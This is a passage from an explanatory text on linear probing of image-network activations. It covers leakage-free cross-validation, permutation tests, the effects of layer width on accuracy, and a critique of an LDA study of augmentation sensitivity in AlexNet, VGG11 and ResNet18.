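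Two photographs can also be near-copies, such as consecutive shots of the same dog. To find these, Lobandi and colleagues gave each image a 64-bit fingerprint that changes little with resizing or recompression, then grouped images whose fingerprints differed from a central image's by at most 6 bits. Activations can also be duplicated. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a language model's short or formulaic answers sometimes produced identical activation vectors, and a probe scored well by matching test vectors to their copies in the training folds.

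scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.GroupKFold* can enforce the grouping. It takes a group label for each image and puts every group in the test set exactly once. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends assigning groups by a fixed function of their names, because a seeded shuffle silently changes the split whenever the dataset grows.

### Testing the rule under new conditions

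Grouped folds keep any photograph from appearing in both training and test data, but every class and every transformation still appears in both. A probe could therefore succeed by combining rules that each work for only some classes. Suppose that blur raises unit 1 in pictures of animals and unit 2 in pictures of vehicles, with no other effect. A probe fitted to all the classes can add the two units and detect blur in both. But a probe fitted to animals alone will use only unit 1 and perform at chance on vehicles.

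A test of cross-condition generalisation shows whether a single rule works for all classes. It fits the transformation probe to eight of the ten classes and tests it on the other two, rotating until every class has been in the test set. If accuracy stays close to its ordinary cross-validated value, blur changes the activations in much the same way whatever the object is. If accuracy drops to 25%, the rule depends on the class, although the threshold alone can cause the drop when the new classes sit higher or lower along an otherwise useful direction. An AUC for each pair of transformations, computed within each class, will show this because it does not depend on the threshold.

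One class probe is fit to plain photographs and tested on blurred versions of the photographs in the held-out fold. A second is fit to the same number of blurred photographs and tested on the same images. If the first gets 40% and the second gets 70%, the class is still linearly decodable under blur, but the boundary has moved. Training a single probe on a mixture of all the versions could hide this shift.

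A probe can score well under new conditions by chance. Yen's probe, trained on one kind of conflict between a text and a model's knowledge, separated 170 statements involving another kind with an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer. But the middle 95% of AUCs for random directions in the same layer ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. When a contrast is small and the groups differ in several ways at once, an arbitrary direction may line up with one of those differences. So a transferred probe needs to be compared with random directions as well as with the chance level of 0.5.

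### Reducing the activations

Alain and Bengio found that the early layers of Inception v3, a large image classifier, have a few million activations per image, and that the weights of a single probe could fill several gigabytes. They suggest using a fixed random subset of the activations, learning a projection to fewer dimensions, or pooling each feature map over its positions. Principal component analysis is one such projection.

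| Method | Numbers kept at checkpoints 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each map | 16, 32, 64, 64 | Where in the image a pattern occurs |
| Random subset of 64 | 64, 64, 64, 64 | Most of the activations in wide layers |
| First 64 principal components | 64, 64, 64, 64 | Directions with little variance |

Averaging each map works well for blur, which weakens fine detail across the whole picture. It works poorly for a transformation that mainly moves things, such as a sideways shift, because a probe on the averages may be at chance even if the shift is clear in the full maps. In the small network, averaging also makes checkpoint 3 identical to checkpoint 4, which consists of those same averages. One compromise is to average within each cell of a coarse grid, such as the four quarters of each map, which keeps some position information.

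Random subsets keep individual positions and do not favour any type of information, but the result depends on which activations the experimenter draws, so it's worth repeating the probe with several subsets. The fraction kept also differs by checkpoint, since 64 activations are 0.4% of checkpoint 1 but all of checkpoint 4.

Principal components summarise the whole layer, but in an early layer the first ones could mostly reflect overall brightness and the position of large shapes. The fine detail that blur removes could be in the discarded components. An experimenter can check for this by keeping more components and seeing whether transformation accuracy jumps.

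If all these methods show the same trend with depth, the reduction is unlikely to have caused it. If transformation accuracy falls only with the averages, the layer may still contain the transformation in the arrangement of its maps.

### Same separation, different accuracy

Wide and narrow layers are difficult to compare even with held-out images. A probe has to estimate its direction from limited data, and its estimate gets worse as the number of activations grows. For two equally common Gaussian groups a Mahalanobis distance Δ apart, a standard approximation for the accuracy of LDA without shrinkage on new images is

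Φ( (Δ/2) × √(1 − d/n) / √(1 + 4d/(nΔ²)) )

where d is the number of activations, n is the number of training images and d is less than n. The factor √(1 − d/n) is the cost of estimating S_W, and the square root below it is the cost of estimating the means. Take 1,600 training images, half of them blurred, and a true distance of 2, at which a perfectly estimated probe would be 84% accurate:

| Activations used | Accuracy on new images |
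|---|---|
| 16 | 84% |
| 64 | 83% |
| 800 | 72% |
| 1,500 | 57% |

The groups are the same in every row. Shrinkage reduces the drop in accuracy as features are added but doesn't remove it. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) simulated activations with a fixed true separation and fitted a penalised linear probe. The probe's accuracy was 65% with 96 features, 61% with 400 and 57% with 1,200.

In the small network, the number of activations per layer falls from 16,384 to 64 with depth. If the probes use all of them, the deeper probes have fewer parameters to estimate, and the drop in estimation error alone could make class accuracy rise with depth. It could also hide a real decline in how well the layers separate the transformations. Replacing each feature map with its average creates the opposite problem, because the number of activations then rises from 16 to 64.

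The number of images has a similar effect. An experimenter with limited computer memory might use fewer images at the widest checkpoints, which would lower accuracy there for reasons unrelated to the network. Braun tested a procedure that compares the accuracy curve across layers with a baseline curve. In one simulator, it gave a false positive 22% of the time when the baseline used half as many items, compared with 7% when the numbers of items matched. In a second simulator, the mismatch made no difference.

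Using the same images and the same number of reduced activations at every checkpoint equalises the comparison. Repeating the probe with other numbers of activations, say 16 and 32, shows whether the trend holds. It also helps to fit the probes on 200, 400 and 800 photographs. If accuracy at checkpoint 1 is still climbing at 800 while accuracy at checkpoint 4 has levelled off, some of the gap between them is due to a shortage of data.

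Another option is to measure separability without fitting a probe to one part of the data and scoring it on another. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that a probe's accuracy depends on its penalty, its stopping point, the split and the handling of unequal groups. They instead estimate how many random dimensions the activations need for the groups to remain linearly separable. Needing fewer dimensions means the groups are more separable. This method has no penalty to tune, but it describes only the images measured, and the result still depends on how many there are. By Cover's theorem, randomly labelled points in general position need about half as many dimensions as there are points, which gives a reference value.

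### Chance for one probe

The chance levels of 10% for the class and 25% for the transformation assume groups of equal size. If the experimenter merges blur, rotation and greyscale into one label, "altered", a probe that always predicts "altered" is right 75% of the time. With balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each label, chance is 50%. In LDA it also makes sense to set all the priors π_k equal, so that the probe isn't biased towards the more common label.

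Small test sets can produce high scores by luck. With random guessing among four transformations on 40 unrelated images, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10. The chance of getting at least 15 right is 5.4%, and the chance of getting at least 16 right is 2.6%. By the usual 5% standard, the probe therefore needs 16 correct answers, or 40% accuracy, to count as above chance. With 4,000 unrelated images, just over 26% would be enough.

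The 4,000 images are four versions each of 1,000 photographs. A class probe will often get all four versions of a photograph right or all four wrong, so its accuracy varies more than the binomial formula for 4,000 images predicts. The transformation probe's accuracy can vary less than the formula predicts. If the probe gave all four versions of each photograph the same label, it would get exactly one right per photograph, and its accuracy would always be 25%. The five cross-validation probes also share most of their training images, so their results are not independent.

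A permutation test deals with these problems by measuring chance directly. Shuffle the labels, rerun the fitting and scoring from the start, and note the accuracy. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + B)

The shuffle for the transformation test has to rearrange the four labels within each photograph, so that every photograph still has one of each. The shuffle for the class test has to move labels between photographs and give all four versions of a photograph the same new label. Shuffling class labels image by image could give versions of the same photograph different labels, which would make the spread of chance scores too narrow.

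Refitting the probe also matters. Braun compared the permutation test, which refits it, with a bootstrap, which resamples the test items but keeps the fitted probe fixed. In simulations with no real effect and a 5% threshold, the bootstrap gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of cases, and the permutation test in no more than 2.5%.

Braun avoided refitting the probe for every shuffle of the labels by using ridge regression, a penalised linear fit whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. The weights depend only on the activations, so they need computing only once. With 1,000 items per group and 2,048 activations, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours for refitting each time. The shortcut also works for two-group LDA, which finds the same direction as ridge regression when the penalty λ is the same.

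### Chance across several checkpoints

Testing more layers makes it more likely that at least one will appear to be above chance by luck. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. Yen tested 21 layers against random directions. One layer's p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.93 after correction, while the last layer's rose from 0.001 to about 0.03. The last layer's result was no longer significant when Yen drew the random directions to match the covariance of the activations under test.

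The number of shuffles determines the smallest possible p-value. With 100 shuffles, it is about 0.01, which becomes about 0.2 after correction for 21 layers, so Yen's test with 100 shuffled-label probes could not have found a significant result. The eight probes on the small network need at least 159 shuffles for the smallest p-value to survive the correction, and 1,000 or more would be sensible.

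Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, which makes Holm's correction stricter than necessary. An alternative is to apply each shuffle at all four checkpoints and keep the highest of the four accuracies. An accuracy from the unshuffled data is then above chance if it exceeds 95% of these maxima, a threshold that already accounts for testing four checkpoints. If the spread of chance scores differs between checkpoints, the experimenter should first put the accuracies on a common scale, or the noisiest checkpoint will set the threshold for all of them.

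Testing each checkpoint against chance does not show whether two checkpoints differ, since one can pass with an accuracy of 27.5% and the next fail with 27%. The comparison should use the same photographs at both checkpoints and test the difference in accuracy. The experimenter can resample whole photographs and refit both probes each time, keeping repeated copies of a photograph in one fold.

A baseline also has its own uncertainty, whether it comes from shuffled labels, an untrained network or anything else. To detect whether a language model had trained on a set of test questions, Braun subtracted an estimated baseline, and one comparison gave a p-value of 0.0075. The baseline changed considerably with the random split used to estimate it. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun no longer counted the result as a detection.

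### What repeating the folds adds

The assignment of examples to folds is arbitrary and slightly affects accuracy, so Kharyuk and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation 100 times and averaged the resulting confusion matrices. They classified sensitivity maps instead of images. A sensitivity map shows, for one unit and one input variable such as blur, how much of the activation's variance at each position is due to that variable. They divided the units of a checkpoint into folds.

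Averaging reduces the part of the error that comes from the assignment, and leaves the part that comes from having only these photographs (or units). If the two parts are independent, the variance of the average over R repeats is roughly

variance due to the photographs + (variance due to the assignment) / R

Suppose the photographs contribute a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and the assignment contributes 0.8. A single run then has a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With 100 repeats it drops to 1.5, and more repeats would not lower it further.

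Treating the 500 fold scores as independent measurements is a common mistake. In this example, the score on a single fold of 200 photographs might have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Dividing by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 0.15 points, which is ten times too small. An accuracy half a point above chance would then look like overwhelming evidence, even though the accuracy on another 1,000 photographs could easily be below chance.

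## What did discriminant analysis find about augmentations in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18?

Kharyuk and colleagues computed sensitivity maps at successive checkpoints along the depth of three image classifiers. Each map shows where one input variable, such as blur or class, accounts for a unit's variance, and they used LDA to predict which variable a map belonged to. With depth, the maps for different augmentations became harder to tell apart, while the maps for class became easier to distinguish from those for blur, greyscale and other augmentations. These results don't show that a linear rule can tell dogs from cars, because LDA was applied to the maps and not to the activations that images produce.

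### The networks and the variables

AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 had already been trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. VGG11 has more layers and smaller filters than AlexNet, and ResNet18 has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next layers. AlexNet correctly classified 56.3% of plain validation photographs, VGG11 68.9% and ResNet18 69.7%.

Kharyuk and colleagues used two sets of augmentations. The first has five: erasing a rectangle, sharpening, greyscale, Gaussian blur, and "rolling", which shifts the picture and moves pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. The second has seven: changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, a horizontal flip, a rotation, and a blur confined to an ellipse.

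Both sets also include the photograph's class, its partition (training or validation) and the order of the augmentations. The order can matter because erasing a rectangle before rotating the picture leaves a tilted rectangle, while rotating first leaves an upright one. In total, the first set has eight variables and the second has ten.

How much variance a variable explains depends on how widely the experimenter varies it. The rotations were mild, at most 10 degrees in either direction, while the contrast factor ran from 0.01, which turns a picture almost uniformly grey, to 3.5. If a unit is more sensitive to contrast than to rotation in this study, the choice of ranges may be part of the reason.

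The sensitivity values also come from images with several changes at once. For one group of measures, every photograph received all the augmentations in the set, in a random order. For a second group, each augmentation was randomly switched on or off. With the first set of augmentations, AlexNet processed about 2.4 million altered images for the first group of measures and 3.9 million for the second. VGG11, which has far more activations to record, processed about 0.6 million and 0.5 million, so its values are probably noisier.

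### Sobol indices and Shapley values

Kharyuk and colleagues divided up the variance of each activation in three ways. A small example with two variables shows how they differ. Suppose that half the photographs show dogs and half show cars, that half of each are blurred, and that one activation has these values:

| | Sharp | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8 | 2 |
| Car | 4 | 2 |

The mean is 4 and the variance is 6. Both variables affect the activation, and they interact, because blur lowers it by 6 for dogs but only by 2 for cars.

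The **first-order Sobol index** of a variable is the share of the variance that it explains alone. Average over everything else, then see how much the average changes with that variable:

S_i = V[ E(f | x_i) ] / V[f]

Here f is the activation, x_i is the variable, E is an average and V is a variance. The average activation is 6 for sharp photographs and 2 for blurred ones. The variance of those two averages is 4 and the total variance is 6, so blur has a first-order index of 4/6, or 67%. The averages for dogs and cars are 5 and 3, which gives class an index of 1/6, or 17%. The remaining 17% comes from the interaction between blur and class, which neither first-order index includes.

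The **total Sobol index** includes every interaction that involves the variable. Hold all the other variables fixed, measure how much the activation still varies, and average the result:

T_i = E[ V(f | all variables except x_i) ] / V[f]

The dogs' values, 8 and 2, have a variance of 9, and the cars' values, 4 and 2, have a variance of 1. These variances average 5, so the total index of blur is 5/6, or 83%. The total index of class is 33%. The two indices add up to more than 100% because each includes the whole interaction between blur and class.

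The **Shapley value** divides interactions between the variables involved. Let c(A) be the variance that a group of variables A explains together, V[E(f | x_A)]. Add the variables one at a time in some order, note how much c rises when variable i joins, and average over all possible orders:

v_i = average over orders of [ c(variables before i, plus i) − c(variables before i) ]

If blur comes first, it explains 4. If it comes after the class, it adds 5, raising the explained variance from 1 to 6. The average is 4.5, or 75% of the explained variance, which leaves 25% for the class.

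| | First-order | Total | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 67% | 83% | 75% |
| Class | 17% | 33% | 25% |
| Sum | 83% | 117% | 100% |

Kharyuk and colleagues used Shapley values for the images with random switches because the usual interpretation of Sobol indices requires independent variables, and with a switch, the strength of the blur depends on whether the blur is on. Shapley values always add up to the total variance. With many variables there are too many orders to try them all, so they averaged over a random sample of 256 orders for AlexNet and ResNet18 and 128 for VGG11.

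The order of the augmentations had a low first-order index and a low Shapley value in every network, but a high total index. This means that order explains little by itself but has many interactions with the other variables. The Shapley values showed an effect of the partition, but the first-order indices did not.

### How LDA sorted the maps

AlexNet's first checkpoint has 64 units, each with a 27 × 27 activation map. Calculating one of the three measures at all 729 positions, for each of the eight variables in the first set, gives 64 × 8 = 512 sensitivity maps. LDA uses the 729 values in a sensitivity map as features to predict which of the eight variables the map belongs to. A random guess is right 12.5% of the time, or 10% for the ten variables in the second set.

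The validation split the units into five folds and was repeated 100 times. All the maps of one unit are therefore on the same side of a split, so LDA has to classify, for example, the blur map of a unit that was not in its training data. This tests whether units in the same layer share a typical pattern of sensitivity to blur.

Kharyuk and colleagues applied LDA to the five checkpoints in each network that they call convolutional, counting the pooling step after the last convolutional layer. They do not name the LDA solver, but their software list includes scikit-learn, whose LDA by default ignores directions with zero variance, as a pseudo-inverse does, and applies no shrinkage.

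A transformation's sensitivity map can be easy to recognise even when the transformation is hard to detect from the activations, and the reverse is also possible. The map is based on variance, which has no sign, so it shows how strongly a unit reacts but not in which direction. Suppose a layer has two units. Blur raises both by 1, while greyscale raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If everything else is equal, each unit's blur and greyscale maps are identical, and LDA can do no better than chance at telling them apart. A probe on the activations could easily separate blurred images from greyscale ones using the second unit.

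A horizontal flip could have the opposite result. Flipping may change each photograph's activations in a pattern typical of flips, which would make the flip maps stand out. A probe might still be unable to tell the mirrored group from the unmirrored one, as in Lenc and Vedaldi's example.

Using Shapley values, Kharyuk and colleagues list the flip among the most separable variables of the second set, yet flipping left AlexNet's accuracy almost unchanged. Changing the hue reduced its accuracy to 33.9%, the largest drop of any augmentation, but hue is not among the variables they list. How recognisable a map is therefore seems a poor guide to how much the augmentation affects the network's answer.

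### The trends with depth

All the variables were well separated at the first checkpoint, in all three networks and with all three measures. Separation worsened in deeper layers, but erasing remained separable longest, even at the deepest checkpoints. Kharyuk and colleagues suggest this is because erasing is a severe distortion that is hard for the network to compensate for and easy for a linear classifier to detect.

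The class became more separable towards the output, but Kharyuk and colleagues describe "either U-shaped or nearly parallel trends", so in at least some cases the class maps were easy to recognise at the first checkpoint, harder in the middle and easier again near the end. They attribute this to the network cancelling the effect of the augmentations and turning its units towards recognising the class.

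The downward trend in overall accuracy has exceptions at the fourth checkpoint in AlexNet, the third and fourth in VGG11, and the fourth in ResNet18. Kharyuk and colleagues don't describe the size or direction of these exceptions. Their text gives no LDA accuracies, only statements such as "well separated" and "tend to decrease", and the confusion matrices are in supplementary figures. It is therefore hard to judge whether a "decay" means a fall from 95% to 80% or from 60% to 20%.

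In the first set, LDA most easily separated erasing, rolling and class. In the second set, it most easily separated flip, rotation, class and partition when it used Shapley values, but only the elliptical blur and class when it used either kind of Sobol index. Several of these variables leave a visible shape in their maps. For example, rolling produces bars along the borders in the first-order indices, where pixels re-enter the picture, and erasing and the elliptical blur produce patches. The networks also differed more from one another with Shapley values than with Sobol indices.

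A second analysis agrees with the LDA results. Kharyuk and colleagues averaged each map over its positions and tested whether units sensitive to one augmentation are also sensitive to another. The correlations between augmentations became more similar with depth. In the early layers, sensitivity to greyscale correlated with sensitivity to saturation, then more with sensitivity to hue, and these correlations weakened towards the last pooling layer in VGG11 and ResNet18. If the differences between augmentations shrink in this way, it makes sense that LDA separates their maps less well. But both analyses start from the same sensitivity values, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

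Individual units don't always follow the trend. Kharyuk and colleagues were surprised that sensitivity to an augmentation sometimes stayed level or increased with depth. One unit at VGG11's last pooling layer was highly sensitive to erasing. A unit at ResNet18's fourth checkpoint responded to rolling and to the elliptical blur, and the map for the blur still showed a clear spatial pattern. A layer can therefore contain units that react strongly to a transformation even where the average map has become hard to classify.

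In a separate experiment, Kharyuk and colleagues cut AlexNet and ResNet18 into segments and fed the hue, saturation or brightness of a photograph directly into each one. The relationships between augmentations were more alike across ResNet18's segments, even distant ones, than across AlexNet's. They attribute this to ResNet18's shortcuts, which may help the effects of a distortion persist for longer.

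### Smaller maps could produce the same trend

The sensitivity maps shrink with depth, so LDA has fewer values to work with at the later checkpoints. The number of activations that Kharyuk and colleagues list for each checkpoint, divided by its number of units, gives the number of positions per map. The number of maps for the first set is in brackets:

| Checkpoint | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
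| 1 | 729 (512) | 12,544 (512) | 3,136 (512) |
| 2 | 169 (1,536) | 3,136 (1,024) | 3,136 (512) |
| 3 | 169 (3,072) | 784 (2,048) | 784 (1,024) |
| 4 | 169 (2,048) | 196 (4,096) | 196 (2,048) |
| 5 | 36 (2,048) | 49 (4,096) | 1 (4,096) |

(For AlexNet's fourth checkpoint, the published list has 3,264 activations. This must be a misprint for 43,264, because only that number gives the stated total.)

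A rough calculation shows how much the shrinking of the maps could matter. If the maps of two variables differed by 0.2 within-class standard deviations at every position and depth, and the positions were uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance would be 0.04 times the number of positions. With perfectly estimated means and covariances, LDA would choose correctly between the two variables 99.7% of the time with 729 positions, 90% with 169 and 73% with 36. In ResNet18, accuracy would fall from nearly 100% at the first checkpoint to 54% at the last, even though each position is equally informative at every depth. Neighbouring positions in real maps are correlated, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it could still account for some or all of the reported decay.

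Estimation error can't explain the general decline in separation, because a shortage of data should hurt the early checkpoints most. At the first checkpoint of both AlexNet and VGG11, LDA had about 410 training maps, for 729 features in AlexNet and 12,544 in VGG11. At AlexNet's last checkpoint, it had about 1,640 training maps for only 36 features. The good separation at the early checkpoints is more impressive given this shortage.

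It might explain one of the irregularities. At ResNet18's third checkpoint, the training folds for the first set contain 816 or 824 maps. Subtracting the eight group means leaves about 812 independent deviations for 784 features. If Kharyuk and colleagues used scikit-learn's default solver, this ratio of deviations to features is close to the worst possible. By the approximation in the previous section, estimating the covariance would multiply the effective distance between groups by √(1 − 784/812), or about 0.19. Accuracy could then drop at the third checkpoint and recover at the fourth, which is where ResNet18 breaks the trend. This is only a possibility, since the solver and the direction of the break are unknown, and it doesn't explain the breaks in AlexNet and VGG11.

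Some checkpoints can be compared more fairly because their maps are the same size. ResNet18's first two have the same number of units and the same number of positions, so a change in accuracy between them can't be due to either. AlexNet's second, third and fourth checkpoints all have 169 positions but different numbers of maps. AlexNet's irregular checkpoint is one of these three, which suggests that map size is not the only influence on accuracy.

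At ResNet18's last checkpoint, each map is a single number, so LDA can't use the map's shape and has to separate the eight variables by their average sensitivity alone. If class accounted for 70% of the variance in every unit, erasing for 10%, and the remaining six variables shared the other 20% equally, LDA would identify class and erasing every time and guess among the other six, for an accuracy of 37.5%. This resembles the reported pattern, in which class and erasing stay separable and other variables do not. But it requires only that two of the shares are larger than the rest, so the other four augmentations could all still leave clear traces in the activations.

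The class maps may be easy to recognise near the output for the same reason. Kharyuk and colleagues found that the first-order index of the class increased with depth, so its maps contain increasingly large values. This rise is more direct evidence of specialisation than the LDA results are. A similar shift appears in *Supplementary material for ICCV submission 667*, which divides the variance of activations for images of cars into parts due to the rotation and the style of the car. Between AlexNet's last pooling layer and its second fully connected layer, the share due to rotation fell from 36.0% to 26.8%, and the share due to style rose from 19.7% to 32.3%. Rotation still accounted for more than a quarter of the variance, so a label could remain easy to decode even as its share falls.

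Anyone can test the effect of map size without rerunning the networks. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *[ILSVRC] Data for "Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks"*, published the sensitivity values for all three networks in a 49.4-gigabyte record. The record's description gives no LDA accuracies, but they can be recomputed from these values. In VGG11, the maps are 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide, so averaging square blocks would reduce the larger maps to 7 × 7. LDA would then have 49 features at each checkpoint. Drawing 64 units at random from every layer would also equalise the number of maps.

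If accuracy still falls with depth after these changes, the maps do become more alike. If it no longer falls, the original decline mostly reflects the loss of spatial detail. In ResNet18, the same method works for the first four checkpoints with a 14 × 14 grid, but the fifth has no spatial detail to compare. Kharyuk and colleagues also point to a companion record for Places365, a collection of scene photographs, which could be used to test whether the decline depends on ImageNet.

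### Damaging the sensitive activations

Kharyuk and colleagues checked the sensitivity values by using them to choose which activations to alter. If a map correctly marks where a layer responds to blur, altering the activations there should affect the network differently when the photograph is blurred than when it is not.

They used the sensitivity maps of one variable at a time as masks and applied them in 17 ways. In one, they multiplied each activation by its sensitivity value, and in another, by 1 minus that value. In the other 15, they selected the most sensitive positions using one of five thresholds and multiplied the activations there by 0, 0.5 or 1.5. For each of the 17 ways, they measured the network's accuracy on plain photographs and on photographs with a single augmentation.

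Kharyuk and colleagues then compared the two lists of 17 accuracies using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how the accuracies rank within each list. The correlation is near 1 when the masks that do the most harm on plain photographs also do the most harm on augmented ones, and lower when the augmentation changes which masks are most harmful. They expected the lowest correlations where the mask and the augmentation matched, for example when masks based on blur sensitivity were applied to a network processing blurred photographs.

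These are the results for the first set with masks based on Shapley values. The first number in each cell is the correlation for the matching mask, and the second is the lowest correlation for any other mask:

| Photographs with | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | 0.821 / 0.875 | 0.858 / 0.917 | 0.978 / 0.985 |
| Sharpening | 0.988 / 0.924 | 0.998 / 0.985 | 0.995 / 0.995 |
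| Rolling | 0.924 / 0.985 | 0.988 / 0.985 | 0.995 / 0.993 |
| Greyscale | 0.919 / 0.946 | 0.875 / 0.980 | 0.993 / 0.993 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.917 / 0.983 | 0.968 / 0.934 | 0.936 / 0.990 |

In AlexNet, the matching mask gave the lowest correlation for every augmentation except sharpening. For sharpened photographs, the blur mask had the greatest effect, which makes sense because blur and sharpening both change how crisp the edges are. In VGG11, the matching mask gave the lowest correlation only for erasing and greyscale. In ResNet18, this pattern is clear only for blur, and most of the other values are so close to 1 that their order means little. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of 17 accuracies lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.998.

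Masks based on first-order Sobol indices gave similar results overall, with some exceptions. For AlexNet with erasing, the mask for the order of the augmentations had a lower correlation (0.772) than the erasing mask (0.819). Masks based on total indices mostly failed to single out the matching augmentation, probably because those indices include interactions with all the other variables.

This test is less informative for the horizontal flip, whose correlations were close to 1 in all three networks, whatever the mask. Flipping hardly changes a network's accuracy, so the lists of accuracies for plain and flipped photographs are almost the same even if the flip maps are correct. The test works best for augmentations that greatly reduce accuracy.

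Kharyuk and colleagues ran a related test on the final layer, which has one output per class. They listed the five classes whose outputs were most sensitive to each augmentation and checked whether masking pushed the network towards predicting them. The clearest case was erasing in AlexNet, where the five classes with the highest first-order Sobol indices were screen, television, monitor, lighter and pedestal. Kharyuk and colleagues point out that screens contain filled rectangles, similar to the one erasing leaves.

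They measured the overlap between these five classes and AlexNet's top five predictions with the Jaccard index, the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share one class have an index of 0.11. For photographs with a rectangle erased, the average index was 0.067 when the most sensitive half of the activations was multiplied by 1.5, and 0.137 when only the most sensitive tenth was. No other augmentation reached 0.01 in AlexNet with these masks, though contrast changes reached 0.089 in ResNet18.

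Together, these checks support the claim that some sensitivity values describe how the networks respond, most clearly for erasing, greyscale and blur in AlexNet. They are much weaker evidence about depth. The masks covered the convolutional checkpoints, but the checks measured the accuracy or predictions of the whole network, so they don't show how well the values work at an early checkpoint compared with a late one. The checks also don't test LDA. Even accurate maps could be hard for LDA to separate, either because the maps are small or because a layer responds to two augmentations in the same places.

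### Testing the activations directly

To test whether the transformation is harder to identify in deeper layers, an experimenter needs to fit LDA to the activations from individual images. Using the same three networks and twelve augmentations would make the results comparable with those of Kharyuk and colleagues.

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so 20 classes provide 1,000 photographs. For the first set of augmentations, each photograph needs six versions, one plain and five with a different augmentation each. A random guess is right 16.7% of the time for the transformation and 5% of the time for the class. The strength of each augmentation should either be fixed or have the same random distribution for every class. The folds can be made the same way as for the small network.

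The first checkpoint has 64 units in all three networks, so averaging each unit's map gives 64 numbers per image. The experimenter can reduce the later checkpoints to 64 principal components to match. For rolling, flips and rotation, a second analysis should keep a coarse grid of values from each map instead of a single average. In ResNet18, this means recording the last convolutional layer's output before the network averages it.

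Some augmentations leave marks that a probe could exploit. Rolling creates a seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet, and a probe can identify the augmentation from the seam without representing how far the picture moved. To test position, the experimenter could instead shift a crop within a larger photograph, which moves the object without creating a seam. Erasing always leaves a filled rectangle, so a high score for erasing shows only that the layer still carries information about that shape.

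The probe should also be run on untrained networks of the same three architectures. If transformation accuracy falls with depth in both trained and untrained networks, pooling and the shrinking feature maps may be the cause. If it falls only in the trained networks, training has made the transformation harder to decode linearly. If it stays high in the trained networks, the decay that Kharyuk and colleagues found is a change in the pattern of sensitivity across units, and the transformation is still easy to decode from the whole layer.

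## What does a probe's confusion matrix show?

Suppose the transformation probe at checkpoint 4 of the small network is right for 70% of the images. A confusion matrix shows where the other 30% went. Each row is a true label, each column is a predicted label, and each cell counts the images with that combination. The counts here are invented:

| True label | Plain | Blurred | Rotated | Greyscale |
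|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 550 | 400 | 25 | 25 |
| Blurred | 500 | 450 | 25 | 25 |
| Rotated | 40 | 40 | 900 | 20 |
| Greyscale | 40 | 40 | 20 | 900 |

The diagonal contains the correct predictions. They add up to 2,800 of 4,000 images, which gives the 70%.

Recall is the share of images with a given label that the probe classifies correctly, so it is calculated along a row of the matrix. The probe classified 450 of the 1,000 blurred images correctly, a recall of 45%. Precision is the share of the probe's predictions of a given label that are correct, so it is calculated down a column. The probe predicted "blurred" 930 times and was right 450 times, a precision of 48%. For rotated images, recall is 90% and precision is 93%.

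Balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls, equals ordinary accuracy here because the four groups are the same size.

Mutual information measures how much the predicted label reveals about the true one:

I = sum over cells of p(i, j) × log₂[ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

Here p(i, j) is the share of all images in the cell, and p(i) and p(j) are the shares in its row and column. With four equally common labels, I runs from 0 bits for guessing to 2 bits for a perfect probe. For the matrix above, I is 1.05 bits. *The Ising decoder* (2010), a study of decoding from groups of neurons, reports I alongside accuracy because accuracy alone does not fully describe a decoder.

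The activations contain at least as much information about the label as the predictions do, since the probe reduces each activation vector to a single guess. Small samples inflate the estimate. With four labels, the increase is roughly 0.16 bits for 40 unrelated images but less than 0.002 bits for 4,000.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Now take a second probe that is right for 700 images in every row and spreads the other 300 evenly over the three wrong labels. A third probe labels all the plain images correctly but calls 400 of the blurred, 400 of the rotated and 400 of the greyscale images plain. All three probes are 70% accurate:

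| Pattern | Lowest recall | Lowest precision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 70% | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| Plain and blurred merged | 45% | 48% | 1.05 bits |
| "Plain" absorbs the errors | 60% | 45% | 0.98 bits |

The probe with evenly spread errors can partly recognise every transformation. The probe that merges plain and blurred reliably recognises rotation and greyscale, but is close to chance at telling plain from blurred. If plain and blurred are treated as one label, recall for that label is 95% for the probe that merges them and 80% for the probe with evenly spread errors. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) call this score group-level recall in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*

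*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) describes a way to measure how much of the mutual information comes from the pattern of errors. The method keeps the diagonal, spreads the errors in each row evenly over the other cells, and recalculates the mutual information. For the matrix with the merged pair, it drops from 1.05 to 0.74 bits, so the pattern of errors contributes 0.31 bits.

The probe's predicted probabilities give another estimate of the information in the activations, but accuracy constrains that estimate very loosely. A theorem in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) implies that a four-way probe with 70% accuracy that never gives the true label a probability below 1% could have an estimate anywhere from −1.4 to 1.7 bits. A negative value means the probe's probabilities are worse than assigning 25% to every label. According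 to the paper, such extremes are unlikely in practice.

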